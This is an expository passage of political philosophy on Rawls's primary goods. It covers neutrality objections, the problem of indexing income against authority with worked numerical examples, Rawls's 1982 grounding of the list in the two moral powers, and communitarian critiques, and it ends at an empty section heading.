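The third defence is that, since every social order will disappoint someone, we should choose the one whose worst-off members have the least to complain about. This does not require everyone to want the same goods. The difference principle suggests this approach because it evaluates institutions by the position of the least advantaged. So does the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon's test for moral principles, under which it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden others much more.

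In Kis's comparison, we first estimate how each order would distribute income over time and find the lowest income group in each. We then pick out the people with communalist values in the lowest group of the individualist order, and the individualists in the lowest group of the communalist order. These people are poor and also lack the kind of social support that they think self-respect requires. If their incomes are the same in the two orders, the better order is the one where the mismatch between their values and the order is easier to bear.

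One of these people might be a widow in a city where she has rights and a small pension but no neighbour owes her anything. Another might be a young man in a village where everyone will help him, but where he was born into his place and duties. To apply the test, we have to say which of them has the heavier burden.

Kis argues that there is no neutral answer. If we ask only who is more unhappy, the result will depend on who is more easily upset, and a person can be very upset about something that does her no real harm. So we have to ask whose frustration is justified. A communalist will say that the young man has what he needs and fails to appreciate it, while an individualist will say the same of the widow. We cannot decide between them without deciding which view of self-respect is right, and we were supposed to be able to use the test without making that decision. Kis notes that Dworkin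 made the same objection to Scanlon.

Some burdens can be compared without a theory of self-respect. If people in one order were starving and people in the other were not, we could say who was worse off. But Kis stipulates equal incomes and equal basic rights, so only the disputed burden is left to compare.

The third defence also conflicts with Rawls's reason for using primary goods. He doubted that people could agree on how to estimate happiness or on how much different plans of life are worth, so he offered primary goods as a measure they could agree on. Comparing the widow's frustration with the young man's would require the kind of judgment that primary goods were meant to make unnecessary.

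### Whose plans the claim fits

Kis objects that all three defences try to show that the primary goods are neutral by relying on some other neutrality that is just as doubtful. Buchanan's defence needs people to be neutral between their present and future convictions. Kymlicka's, on Kis's reading, needs free choices to lead to the same outcome wherever a society begins, and the comparison of the worst off needs a neutral measure of burdens. Kis concludes that no defence is likely to work. The failure of these three doesn't prove that every defence would fail, but the cases he describes are enough to show that the claim is false if it is about every rational plan.

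The claim that everyone has reason to want more primary goods still holds for a great many plans. Having more of them helps, or at least does no harm, when a person can pursue her aims alone or with willing companions, and when those aims don't depend much on how everyone else lives. This is true of the violinist, the grass counter, and the ascetic who gives his money away. It is also true of many communal lives. A monastery needs the freedom to recruit and to worship, and money to repair the roof. Its monks may own nothing themselves, but they have no reason to fear a larger share for the monastery.

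The claim fits badly when a person's good requires a certain kind of society around her. Schwartz's socialist, the old conservative, and the villagers who live by gifts are all examples. They can lose when other people have more money or liberty, and refusing their own share does not restore what they have lost. The Russian nobleman is a different kind of exception, since he wants to protect his plan from himself.

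Nobody has counted how many people belong to each group. Most people in a modern market society probably want more income and more freedom, but a survey taken there would be weak evidence that the list is neutral. If Kis is right about how gift networks disappear, people who value them may be few today partly because markets have already displaced the networks.

Kis finds a similar difficulty in Rawls's later work, where Rawls no longer addresses his theory of justice to all rational people. As Kis reads *Political Liberalism*, Rawls expects people who live under a constitutional democracy to come to share its basic political ideas and to adapt their religious and ethical views where the two conflict. The views that survive will then be compatible with wanting the primary goods. Kis doubts that people will always adjust their religious and ethical views rather than their political ones. He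 also objects that a theory addressed only to citizens of constitutional democracies can no longer show that constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. The socialist would object more simply that the claim would come to fit everyone only because people like her had changed their minds or died out.

The objections damage some items on the list more than others. Schwartz's socialist complains about wealth, but she needs freedom of speech and association as much as anyone, if only to persuade people to join her. The old conservative does object to freedom of speech, but he wants to replace it with power over what other people may say. The socialist asks for no such power, so her case is more troubling for Rawls. It concerns income and wealth, where he thought the argument for his theory was less evident. Just institutions make her way of life harder to sustain, and whether that is unfair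 to her depends on whether neutrality concerns the effects of institutions or the reasons for them.

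## Weighing the primary goods against each other

Even people who all want more of every primary good can disagree about which combination is better. The journalist preferred extra liberty, while the shopkeeper preferred extra income. Such disagreements matter for the difference principle because Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their shares of these goods.

Imagine a society whose members have the same liberties and opportunities, and differ only in income and authority at work. On a scale from 0 to 10, clerks have an income of 8 and authority of 5, while office cleaners have 7 and 2. Members of farming cooperatives have an income of 3, but they run their farms together, so their authority is 6. The cleaners are worse off than the clerks, who have more of both goods. Whether they are also worse off than the farmers depends on how much income matters relative to authority.

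To settle this, Rawls needs an index, a rule that combines several goods into one measure of how well off a person is. A simple index gives each good a weight and adds the results:

index = w × income + (1 − w) × authority

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. If w is 0.6, the cleaners score 5 and the farmers 4.2, so the farmers are the least advantaged. If w is 0.4, the cleaners score 4 and the farmers 4.8, so the cleaners are the least advantaged. A government that can afford to help only one group has to choose a weight first, and the list of primary goods doesn't include one.

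The parties in the original position have the same difficulty when one principle would bring more opportunity but less wealth than another. Wolff (2013) complains in *The Indexing Problem Part One* that Rawls glosses over this difficulty.

### How Rawls limits the problem

Rawls thought the problem of weighing primary goods was smaller than it looks, partly because of his priority rules. If the basic liberties are equal and fair equality of opportunity holds, nobody has to weigh liberties and opportunities against the other primary goods. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, the goods left to weigh are the rights and prerogatives of authority, and income and wealth.

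He also thought that only the least advantaged group needs an index. Better-off groups often have more of every good that is unequally shared, so we don't need weights to see that they are better off, as with the clerks and the cleaners. To find weights for the least advantaged, Rawls would take the standpoint of a representative member of that group and ask which combination of goods it would be rational for her to prefer. He admits that this relies on intuitive estimates.

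But we can't consult a representative of the least advantaged until we know which group that is, and we need the index to find out. Suppose the cleaners care twice as much about income as about authority, and the farmers twice as much about authority as about income, which may be why they took those jobs. By the cleaners' weights, the cleaners score about 5.3 and the farmers 4. By the farmers' weights, the cleaners score about 3.7 and the farmers 5. Each group's representative would conclude that the other group is the least advantaged.

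The economist Kenneth Arrow was also sceptical of Rawls's suggestion. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes Arrow's 1973 comment that weighing several primary goods is in principle as difficult as comparing different people's well-being. Rawls had introduced primary goods partly to avoid those comparisons.

Another economist, Serge-Christophe Kolm, proposed to solve the problem with "fundamental preferences", which rank personal characteristics together with external goods. If everyone shared one such ranking, it could serve as the index. Rawls rejected this because he thought citizens' conceptions of the good were incommensurable as well as opposed. He replied that economists were wrong to expect an accurate measure of some psychological attribute, and that choosing an index is "a moral and practical problem".

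This reply clarifies the task but doesn't supply the weights. Extending the lexical order so that authority always came before income would remove the need for weights, but then any gain in authority, however small, would outweigh any loss of income. The farmers would count as better off than the clerks even if they had nothing to eat. Rawls defends a strict ranking for the basic liberties, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept one between authority and income.

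### Measuring advantage by income and wealth alone

Rawls returned to the index in "Social unity and primary goods", an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams. He says that the parties need to agree only on the general form of the index and on some constraints, such as the priority of liberty. People can settle the details at later stages, when they know more about their society. He also says that the least advantaged are those with the lowest index over a complete life, so a chance of rising out of that group doesn't count as one of their goods.

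For most of the essay, Rawls uses the difference principle in its "simplest form", which measures advantage by lifetime expectations of income and wealth. This measure needs no weights because it leaves out the powers of office and the social bases of self-respect. He also sets aside special medical needs, which became central to a separate objection. He offers the simplest form as an example, not as a solution to the general problem.

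Rawls admits that the simplest form presumably cannot decide between a property-owning democracy, where productive assets are privately but widely owned, and democratic socialism, where they belong to society. Suppose the lowest-paid workers would earn 100 in a property-owning democracy and 95 under socialism, where they would also have more say in running their workplaces. The simplest form favours the property-owning democracy, although many socialists would gladly give up 5 of income for the extra say. To compare the systems properly, Rawls would have to weigh income and wealth against powers of office and self-respect.

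This is a large concession, because institutions that give people different incomes often give them different authority and standing too. The simplest form is therefore least helpful for choosing between economic systems, which is one of the main purposes of a theory of justice. Bradford, in *Rawlsian Justice and Preferences Over Work*, traces the difficulty to neoclassical economics, whose analysis of welfare leaves out people's preferences about work. He argues that Rawls's parties therefore care about how much people receive but not about who owns the productive assets. If Bradford is right, Rawls cannot simply say that his theory leaves the question of ownership open, because the theory already leaves out some of the reasons people care about ownership.

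The simplest form can also select an arrangement when everyone prefers another. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1979 that it conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which one arrangement is better than another if everyone prefers it. For example, the poorest workers might earn 100 for a fifty-hour week under one arrangement and 95 for a forty-hour week under another, and everyone, rich or poor, might prefer the shorter week. If only income counts, the difference principle still selects the longer one.

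Rawls replies in the 1982 essay that this isn't a serious problem, because the Pareto principle has only a subordinate role in his theory and there are good reasons to compare people by their primary goods. He never meant to maximise satisfaction. But a party behind the veil knows that if everyone prefers the shorter week, she does too, whoever she turns out to be, so she has a reason to reject a principle that selects the longer one. Rawls could avoid this example by adding leisure to the primary goods, but then he would have to weigh it against income.

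In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), Gibbard objects that the difference principle depends on the index of primary goods for its content, yet Rawls doesn't adequately explain how to construct it. He proposes a version that replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked.

### More of everything and what people prefer

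Gibbard's work belongs partly to social choice theory, a branch of economics that studies how to turn many people's preferences into a single ranking. Plott (1978), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, had already announced an impossibility result about Rawls in his subtitle. Later work found a conflict that arises even without a complete index. It concerns two principles that both seem obvious:

- **Dominance:** if one person has more of every good than another, she is better off.
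- **Respect for rankings:** if a person prefers one bundle of goods to another, she is better off with the one she prefers.

Suppose Ana and Ben both want income and authority, but Ana cares twice as much about income and Ben twice as much about authority. If x is income and y is authority, Ana ranks bundles by 2x + y and Ben ranks them by x + 2y. A bundle such as (10, 2) contains 10 of income and 2 of authority. We can now make four comparisons:

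1. Ben with (11, 3) has more of both goods than Ana with (10, 2), so by dominance he is better off.
2. Ana prefers (10, 2) to (3, 10), since she scores them 22 and 16. She is therefore better off with (10, 2).
3. Ana with (3, 10) has more of both goods than Ben with (2, 9), so by dominance she is better off.
4. Ben prefers (2, 9) to (11, 3), since he scores them 20 and 17. He is therefore better off with (2, 9).

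Ben with (11, 3) is therefore better off than Ana with (10, 2), who is better off than she would be with (3, 10). Ana with (3, 10) would be better off than Ben with (2, 9), who would be better off than he is with (11, 3). This implies that Ben with (11, 3) is better off than Ben with (11, 3), which is impossible, so at least one of the two principles must be rejected.

Ana's scores only record which bundles she prefers, and nobody has compared them with Ben's, so the comparisons don't involve any measure of happiness. The example also doesn't need unusual people such as hermits, because Ana and Ben both always want more of both goods.

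Fleurbaey proves that, except in cases with only a few scattered bundles, an index can satisfy both principles only if everyone ranks all the bundles in the same order. This is condition (2) of what Kis calls the assumption of neutrality. A defender of Rawls therefore cannot drop this condition and keep only the claim that more is better if the index must both respect people's own rankings and compare one person's position with another's by dominance.

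Fleurbaey explains that a person can have more of everything than someone else and still be far from the mix that suits her. Ben's 11 units of income are worth little to him, while Ana's smaller bundle is close to what she wants. Judging them only by the amounts they hold ignores how well those amounts suit them.

In *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, Pattanaik and Xu (2007) find a similar conflict when people are compared by their "functionings", the things they manage to do or be, such as being well nourished. Their second principle requires only minimal respect for differences between individuals' evaluations or between communities' norms. Fleurbaey reports that the conflict already arises if one bundle is better than another for one person and worse for someone else. Replacing Rawls's goods with functionings therefore doesn't remove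 the conflict.

One might reply that primary goods are means, and that they matter for the range of options they give a person rather than for how well the resulting bundle suits her. Fleurbaey considers this by replacing each bundle with a set of bundles to choose from. Dominance looks more plausible here, since someone with a larger set can at least make her own choice. But the same conflict arises, because people can prefer different sets. Fleurbaey thinks they should have some say in what their options are, and this seems right, since a wide choice of management posts isn't much use to someone who wants to work alone.

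Rawls came close to accepting the point. In *Political Liberalism* he assumes that citizens' plans require roughly the same kinds of primary goods, and concedes that without such assumptions "the index problem is known to be insoluble". The assumption may be reasonable for food or personal safety, but it's less convincing for income and authority at work, where people with ordinary plans make different trade-offs.

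### Common weights or personal ones

The philosopher Richard Arneson presented the choice as a dilemma in 1990. According to Fleurbaey, he argued that if Rawls uses the same weights for everyone, his theory is a kind of perfectionism, because it judges people who would weigh the goods differently by someone else's conception of the good life. If Rawls instead lets the weights follow each person's preferences, his theory seems to become a form of welfarism, which compares people by how well satisfied they are.

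Ana and Ben's four situations illustrate both options. The second column of numbers gives the goods equal weight by adding them together. The last column comes from a method Fleurbaey recommends, which is to find the bundle with equal amounts of both goods that the person would find exactly as good as her own.

| Situation | Person's own score | Common index, x + y | Equivalent equal bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
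| Ben with (11, 3) | 17 | 14 | (5.67, 5.67) |
| Ana with (10, 2) | 22 | 12 | (7.33, 7.33) |
| Ana with (3, 10) | 16 | 13 | (5.33, 5.33) |
| Ben with (2, 9) | 20 | 11 | (6.67, 6.67) |

The common index satisfies dominance, but it ranks (3, 10) above (10, 2) for Ana and (11, 3) above (2, 9) for Ben, and both of them prefer the reverse. Rawls could reply that he isn't trying to measure satisfaction, and that citizens can adjust their aims to the goods they can expect. This is a reasonable answer to someone who demands a larger income because he has developed a taste for expensive wine. But Ana is objecting to the claim that she would be better off with a bundle she likes less, not asking for a larger share.

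Comparing Ana's and Ben's own scores would respect their rankings, but the size of the scores is arbitrary. If Ben's formula were 2x + 4y, his preferences would be the same but all his scores would double, and he would appear better off than Ana in every situation in the table. To prevent this, we would need to know that one point represents the same amount of welfare for both of them, and Rawls wanted to avoid such comparisons.

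The economist John Roemer thought Arneson had missed a third possibility, an index that follows each person's preferences without measuring welfare. The method in the table's last column is an example. Doubling Ben's scores doesn't change his equivalent bundles, because they depend only on which bundles he finds equally good. Fleurbaey calls such methods the fairness approach, and he seems right that they escape Arneson's dilemma.

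They escape it by giving up most of dominance. Ben with (11, 3) now counts as worse off than Ana with (10, 2), although he has more of both goods. Dominance holds only between bundles that each contain equal amounts of income and authority, such as (5, 5) and (6, 6).

Someone also has to choose the reference bundles. If they contained two units of income for each unit of authority, Ana's (10, 2) would be equivalent to (8.8, 4.4) and Ben's (2, 9) to (10, 5). Ana would then be worse off, whereas in the table Ben is. Fleurbaey suggests that a principle of fairness can guide the choice, for example that everyone has a right to an equal share of the available resources. An equal share of Ana's and Ben's combined resources is (6, 5.5). Ana finds her bundle as good as about 1.26 times that share, and Ben finds his as good as about 1.18 times it, so Ben is worse off. This choice of reference is principled,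 but it is a moral judgment that does not follow from the list of primary goods.

### Accepting only what all the weights agree on

Sen would settle for a partial ranking. He would decide which weights are admissible and accept only the comparisons that come out the same under all of them. He calls this the "intersection approach" and thinks it "can indeed take us quite a distance".

Suppose we agree that neither income nor authority should count for more than twice as much as the other. Then w in the original index can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. Since the scores change steadily with w, we only need to check the two ends of this range.

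| Group | Income, authority | Index at w = 1/3 | Index at w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 8, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Cleaners | 7, 2 | 3.67 | 5.33 |
| Farmers | 3, 6 | 5 | 4 |

The clerks are better off than both the cleaners and the farmers under every admissible weight. Dominance had already ranked them above the cleaners, but it could not rank them above the farmers, who have more authority.

But it leaves the cleaners and the farmers unranked, because the cleaners are worse off when w is below 1/2 and the farmers are worse off when w is above 1/2. We know the clerks are not the least advantaged, but we don't know which of the other two groups is. If the government can help both, it doesn't need to know. If it has to choose between them, it needs a narrower range of weights or some other way to decide.

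The result also depends on which weights we allow. If w could be 0, so that only authority counted, the farmers would score 6 and the clerks 5, and we could no longer say that the clerks are better off. People who think income hardly matters will want to allow such weights, and those who exclude them have to explain why.

Weighing the goods is also difficult if some people don't want more of a good at all. In his Tanner lecture *The Standard of Living*, Sen distinguishes identifying the things that have value from the rest of valuing them. He concedes that this distinction would face a serious problem if some things had positive value in some cases and negative value in others. The hermit's income may be an example. Sen thinks most of these cases involve things that are useful only as means, and that we can largely avoid the problem by looking at the ends they serve. He expects the problem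 to be worse for measures of wealth than for measures of what people can do and be.

Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, argue that Sen's intersection approach does not solve the conflict between an index of goods and the Pareto principle. Ana and Ben's case suggests why. Having more of both goods is better under any positive weights, so the approach includes both dominance comparisons in the cycle. It avoids the contradiction only by not ranking Ana's two bundles against each other, or Ben's. Under weights from 1/3 to 2/3, her (10, 2) scores between 4.67 and 7.33 and her (3, 10) between 5.33 and 7.67, and their order changes with the weight. But Ana knows which she prefers, and if we add her preference and Ben's to the ranking, the cycle returns.

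Sen's approach is useful when many reasonable sets of weights lead to the same conclusion. It can show that a group is badly off without an exact measure, and it can identify which disputes depend on the weights. Rawls wanted more from the index, which he expected to give citizens a shared basis for their claims on one another. In the 1982 essay, he tries to base the relative importance of the goods on citizens' two moral powers rather than on Ana's or Ben's preferences.

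## The conception of the person behind the list

Ana and Ben disagreed about income and authority because each judged a bundle of goods by how well it served a particular plan of life. In his 1982 essay "Social Unity and Primary Goods", Rawls switched from judging the goods by people's plans to asking what people need to live together as citizens. He assumed that these needs are the same for everyone.

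Rawls also denies that primary goods depend on human psychology alone. He says even a comprehensive survey of people's final ends would not settle the list, because people may share few ends, and those may not suit the purposes of justice. For example, if a survey found that almost everyone wants to be popular, knowing influential people would be a useful means to that end, but few people would say that justice requires the government to distribute such contacts fairly.

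### Citizens with two moral powers

Rawls begins the new derivation with a description of citizens. They can take part in social cooperation over a complete life, and each of them has two moral powers:

- **A capacity for a sense of justice:** she can understand fair terms of cooperation and keep to them.
- **A capacity for a conception of the good:** she can form a view of what makes a life worth living, revise it and pursue it rationally.

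Rawls then ranks citizens' interests. Their "highest-order" interests are in developing and exercising these two powers, while their interest in achieving their current aims is only "higher-order". He takes a violinist's desire to play well seriously, but in questions of justice he gives more weight to her ability to judge whether music deserves so much of her life, and to her ability to deal fairly with other people while she pursues it.

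The two powers already appear in the first edition, where Rawls uses them to explain why people have a claim to equal justice. In 1982 he also uses them to choose the primary goods. The parties in the original position become representatives instructed to do the best they can for citizens who have these powers. They know which of a citizen's interests come first, though they still don't know what any particular citizen wants.

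Rawls puts the contrast with utilitarianism in two formulas, which in slightly simplified notation are:

utilitarian measure: w = u(x, y)

Rawls's measure: g = f(x, p)

In the utilitarian formula, w is a person's well-being, x is her circumstances, including her wealth and rights, and y is everything about her that affects how satisfied she is, such as her desires and talents. In Rawls's formula, g is her index, x is her share of the primary goods, and p describes a free and equal citizen with both moral powers. Two people in the same circumstances can differ in well-being because y varies from person to person, but two citizens with the same primary goods always have the same index because p is the same for everyone. By Rawls's measure, Ana and Ben are therefore equally well off whenever they have the same bundle, and the hermit's dislike of money makes no difference.

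Kis had objected that different plans rank the mixtures of goods differently. That objection no longer applies, because the formula no longer includes plans. But Rawls does not say exactly what f is, so we still can't tell whether the cleaners or the farmers are the least advantaged. He also has to explain why people should accept p as a description of themselves.

### Deriving the goods again

Rawls goes through the list a second time and connects each item to the moral powers or to the aims people form with them:

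- **Basic liberties:** freedom of thought and liberty of conscience let people develop both powers. A person who may not read about other religions cannot seriously judge her own, and one who may not discuss the laws gets little practice in judging what is just.
- **Freedom of movement and choice of occupation:** people need these to pursue their aims and to act on a decision to change them.
- **Powers and prerogatives of office:** positions of responsibility give people room to use their social capacities and their capacity for self-government.
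- **Income and wealth:** people can exchange these for many different things, and so use them for a wide range of ends.
- **The social bases of self-respect:** citizens need a lively sense of their own worth if they are to use their powers and pursue their aims with confidence.

The liberties fit this argument best, because nobody can freely reconsider her religion in a country that punishes people for leaving it. The argument for income is weaker. People need food, schooling and some leisure to develop the moral powers, but this shows only that they need enough income, not that more is always better. Suppose an income of 40 is enough. Under the difference principle, an arrangement that gives the least advantaged 120 would still be better than one that gives them 100, but people's need to develop the moral powers doesn't justify that ranking. Rawls can say that the extra 20 helps people pursue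 their aims, and he describes income as useful for almost any end. But then he is relying on people's plans again, and the socialist can repeat that her plan goes worse in the richer society.

Rawls himself raises the related question of why citizens with equal needs should not have equal shares of everything. He says he cannot argue the point in the essay. He replies only that the parties may know that everyone needs these goods and still find it rational to allow inequalities that leave the least advantaged with more.

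The ranking of citizens' interests also supports the priority of liberty. The basic liberties secure the conditions in which people can use their moral powers, while additional income mainly helps them achieve the aims they already have. If a government offered every worker a 20 per cent pay rise in exchange for giving up elections and letting a censor decide what may be printed, a worker who thinks only of her present aims might accept. Her representative in the original position would refuse, because the censor would make it harder for her to find out whether those aims are worth pursuing.

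The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised Rawls's account of liberty in 1973, and in the 1990 preface Rawls calls that account one of the most serious weaknesses of the first edition. He gave a better version in another 1982 essay, "The Basic Liberties and Their Priority", which asks what liberties people need for two purposes. They need the vote and freedom of political speech to judge whether their society's basic institutions are just, and liberty of conscience and freedom of association to decide how to live. This test also helps to keep the list of basic liberties short. A right to open a shop on the weekly day of rest serves neither purpose, so a town that wants one quiet day can close shops by law without violating a basic liberty.

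The argument depends on how it ranks people's interests. Someone who cares more about living by her faith than about being able to reconsider it can follow every step and still reject that ranking.

### What was implicit in 1971

Rawls's 1971 argument relied on a moral judgment that he had not clearly stated. The judgment is that, in questions of justice, a person's ability to judge and change her aims matters more than her success in achieving the aims she has. In his 1982 essay, Rawls says that general facts about human life help to determine the list only in light of a conception of the person "given in advance".

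Rawls also says explicitly that the list is based on needs rather than wants, and that what someone needs depends on the role in which we consider her. A doctor asks what will restore a patient's health, a teacher may ask how hard a pupil has tried, and a friend choosing a birthday present asks what will please. For questions of justice, Rawls considers people only as citizens. A strong desire does not give a citizen a claim to what she desires, just as a strong religious conviction does not give her a claim to suppress other religions. Society guarantees her a fair share of the primary goods, and she is responsible for adjusting her aims to that share.

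This gives Rawls new answers to some of the earlier objections. Buchanan had argued that it is rational for everyone to keep their aims open to revision, and Kis's ascetic seemed to be a counterexample. Rawls can now agree that the ascetic has no reason to save for a conversion he would be ashamed of, but still say that the ascetic, as a citizen, needs the freedom to convert. Rawls can give a similar answer to the case of the old conservative who wanted to censor the public.

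These answers make the theory less thin. Strictly speaking, it still contains no principle of justice, because a description of citizens does not specify how to divide anything. But the description is a moral ideal, so the value judgment behind the list is now explicit and critics no longer have to uncover it. The dispute over the bias that Nagel and Schwartz saw in the primary goods becomes a dispute about whether this ideal is a good one.

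### Selves and their attachments

Sandel's *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, also published in 1982, takes up Rawls's remark in *A Theory of Justice* that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". Rawls asks us to accept the principles that people would choose without knowing their aims and loyalties. Sandel argued that such a choice can have authority over us only if we really are selves that are complete before we have any aims. My religion and my family would then be things I own and could give up without becoming someone else.

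Sandel thought that Rawls's conception of the person is false of most people, because some attachments partly make up who a person is, and she discovers them by reflecting on her life instead of choosing them. A woman who grew up in a mining town may find that she cannot describe what matters to her without mentioning the town. If so, her highest interest is not obviously in being able to revise her ends. She may have more reason to want a society that keeps such towns alive than one that protects that ability.

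Sandel also thought that Rawls's picture of the self undermines the difference principle. Rawls treats the distribution of talents as in some respects a common asset, so a gifted surgeon may earn more only under arrangements that also benefit the least advantaged. Sandel asked why her talents should be an asset of her particular society rather than of nobody. The natural answer is that she already belongs to a community whose members owe each other something. But Rawls cannot easily give that answer if people's ties to their communities are not part of who they are.

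MacIntyre had made a broader complaint in *After Virtue* (1981). He argued that each of us comes to moral questions as somebody's daughter, a citizen of a certain city or a member of a trade, and inherits debts and expectations with these roles. He thought Rawls pictures society as a group of strangers shipwrecked on an island, who need rules because they have nothing else in common. In MacIntyre's view, this is why Rawls gives desert no central place in justice. We can say what somebody deserves for contributing to a common task only if we agree what the task is and why it is good. Rawls does leave desert out, as his comparison between citizens and pupils confirms, but he does so deliberately, because citizens with different conceptions of the good do not agree about the task.

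Kymlicka replied to Sandel in his 1989 book *Liberalism, Community, and Culture*. He argued that liberals need only claim that a person can question any one of her ends while keeping others in place, not that a self can exist without ends. When the woman from the mining town wonders whether to leave, she compares the person she is with the person she might become, and both have attachments. Sandel allows that people can redraw the boundaries of their identity by reflecting on them, so Kymlicka found it hard to see how Sandel's view of the self differs from the liberal one.

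Kymlicka seems right about the self, and Rawls also did not think of people as empty choosers. In his 1982 essay, he accuses utilitarians of treating them that way. If everyone shared a single ranking of characters and circumstances together, as Kolm proposed, a person would have reason to give up her loyalties whenever different ones would move her up the ranking. Rawls calls people who are ready to do this "bare persons", and he thinks they have no life that is distinctively theirs. By contrast, he describes a society in which some people value gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while others value self-discipline, risk and rivalry. Each group finds the other's way of life distasteful, and they share no ranking that could place one above the other.

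But even if people can revise their deepest aims, it doesn't follow that this ability should outrank the aims themselves. A believer may admit that she could lose her faith, yet see this as a danger rather than a power she wants the state to protect. Kymlicka's reply answers the objection that Rawls misdescribes the self, but not the objection to how Rawls ranks the self's interests.

### Goods that people dispute less

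Taylor's "The Diversity of Goods", also in the Sen and Williams collection, argues against any theory that tries to settle moral questions by a single procedure, whether by adding up happiness or by asking what free and rational people would agree to. Such theories are attractive because they let us avoid disputes about which lives are admirable. Taylor thinks these disputes are central to moral thought. He mentions people who live for personal integrity, for Christian charity as Mother Teresa practised it, for liberation from domination, or for the courage to see the world without comforting illusions.

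People who live by one of these goals regard it as higher than other aims, not merely as something they want more. A person who doesn't care for money has no reason to pursue it, and nobody need criticise her. But people who believe in integrity see someone who doesn't care about it at all as insensitive or cowardly. A theory that treats both goals as preferences leaves out this difference.

Taylor then asks why philosophers treat some goods as more secure than others. He accepts the principle that everyone counts equally, but thinks it needs a defence like any other moral belief. It can seem to be a morally neutral rule of reasoning because few people now deny it, but the average ancient Greek did not apply it to his Thracian slave. In Taylor's view, philosophers have favoured certain goods because they are easier to defend in argument. He compares these philosophers to a drunk who drops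 his key in a dark corner but looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there.

The comparison fits the list of primary goods rather well, since Rawls chose it partly because people who disagree about how to live can still accept it. But he can defend his choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he had no universal moral principle and confined his theory to politics. He wanted terms that opponents could accept as a public standard, not a list of everything that makes a life good, so it was sensible to look among the goods that people dispute least.

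Taylor can answer that politics also involves higher and lower ways of life. Many people value self-government because they think it is a better way to live than under even an enlightened despot, and not only because it protects their rights. Rawls includes the political liberties on his list, but as conditions for using the moral powers, which omits the main reason that someone who thinks active citizenship is the best life has for valuing them. Rawls leaves that reason out because other citizens don't share it, and this is a decision about which reasons should count in politics. Taylor had asked philosophers to state the moral convictions behind their procedures. Rawls states his in the same volume, but stating them doesn't show that they deserve priority over the goods he leaves out.

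### One list for every society

In the same volume, the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire compares the figure behind the veil of ignorance to the abstract, universal man in neo-classical drapery in some of Reynolds's paintings. Hampshire accepts that principles of justice should be open to argument anywhere, but holds that other moral claims belong to a particular way of life, as rules of grammar belong to a particular language. Every society thinks that the living must treat the dead properly, for example, but they differ about what proper treatment is. He adds that even property rights depend partly on local custom.

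The American political theorist Michael Walzer went further in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), denying that any single list of primary goods fits all societies, unless its terms are so abstract that it can't guide particular distributions. His example is bread, which can be food, the body of Christ or a means of hospitality. If these uses conflict, we can't assume that nourishment comes first everywhere. Walzer concluded that whether a distribution is fair depends on what the good means to the people who share it.

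Income illustrates Walzer's objection. Rawls calls it an all-purpose means, but it serves many purposes only where many things are for sale. In a society where land stays within families and priests inherit their offices, a large income might buy little that people value. Walzer's objection would be strong if Rawls had claimed in 1971 that every rational person in any society has reason to want more income.

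But Walzer's alternative has a serious drawback, because if shared meanings determine what is fair, a caste society whose members really accept its hierarchy can be just by its own standards. Walzer accepted this, though he doubted that people at the bottom of such a society share its meanings as fully as those at the top suppose. With Rawls's list, an outsider can at least say that the lower castes have too few liberties and opportunities. By 1982, however, Rawls was no longer offering the list to every society. He defended it partly by appealing to practical experience with democratic institutions, which he thought had shown that a society can provide these goods to everyone.

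### The person as a political idea

In his 1985 essay *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says he tries to draw only on ideas found in the institutions of a constitutional democracy and the public traditions of interpreting them. The conception of the person is one of these ideas. It describes how people in a democracy regard each other when they argue about their basic institutions, not what a self really is. He says that reasoning in the original position no more commits us to a theory of the self than playing Monopoly commits us to thinking we are landlords.

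Rawls also concedes a good deal to Sandel. In private life, citizens may have devotions and loyalties that they believe they could not and should not stand apart from, but their rights don't depend on them. Saul of Tarsus's whole life changed when he became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus, yet in a modern democracy he would have kept the same vote and property. For Rawls, then, the freedom to revise one's ends becomes a legal and political status, which a citizen has even if she never thinks of using it.

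Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, applies this approach to the whole theory. He calls a religious, philosophical or moral view of life a "comprehensive doctrine", and says that free institutions normally produce many reasonable doctrines that cannot all be true. He explains this by the "burdens of judgment", the reasons sensible people reach different conclusions. For instance, the evidence on hard questions is complex, and people weigh it differently because they have lived different lives. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* reports the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that this modest idea can support liberal principles without appeal to controversial values such as autonomy.

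*Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* discusses the argument that it is unreasonable to expect a person to endorse a comprehensive doctrine she cannot reconcile with her own reasonable one. So a constitution should depend on a political conception that people can accept from within every reasonable doctrine, not on any comprehensive doctrine. Otherwise it would be open to the same objection. Rawls calls this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might accept liberty of conscience because God wants a free faith, a follower of Kant because it respects autonomy, and someone with no systematic philosophy because it has worked well. Because each has her own moral reasons, the agreement is more than a truce that people would break if they became strong enough.

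Wenar (2004) recalls in *The Unity of Rawls's Work* that critics accused Rawls of contradicting nearly everything that had made his earlier work important. The list of primary goods changed little, but Rawls's justification for it did change. In 1971 he meant it to rest on what rational people want, and in 1982 on an ideal of the person. His later work keeps that ideal but presents it as one that citizens of democracies already share or can come to share.

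In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) accepted that this rescues the priority of the right from controversies about the self, but only by making it vulnerable in other ways. One of his examples is the 1858 debate between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted national politics to set aside whether slavery was wrong, because Americans disagreed about it. Lincoln answered that setting the question aside made sense only if slavery was not the evil he believed it to be. Rawls can condemn slavery because it denies people the status of citizens, but only by taking a moral stand on what people are owed. Sandel also asked whether reasonable people might disagree about justice as well as about the good.

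### Believers outside the consensus

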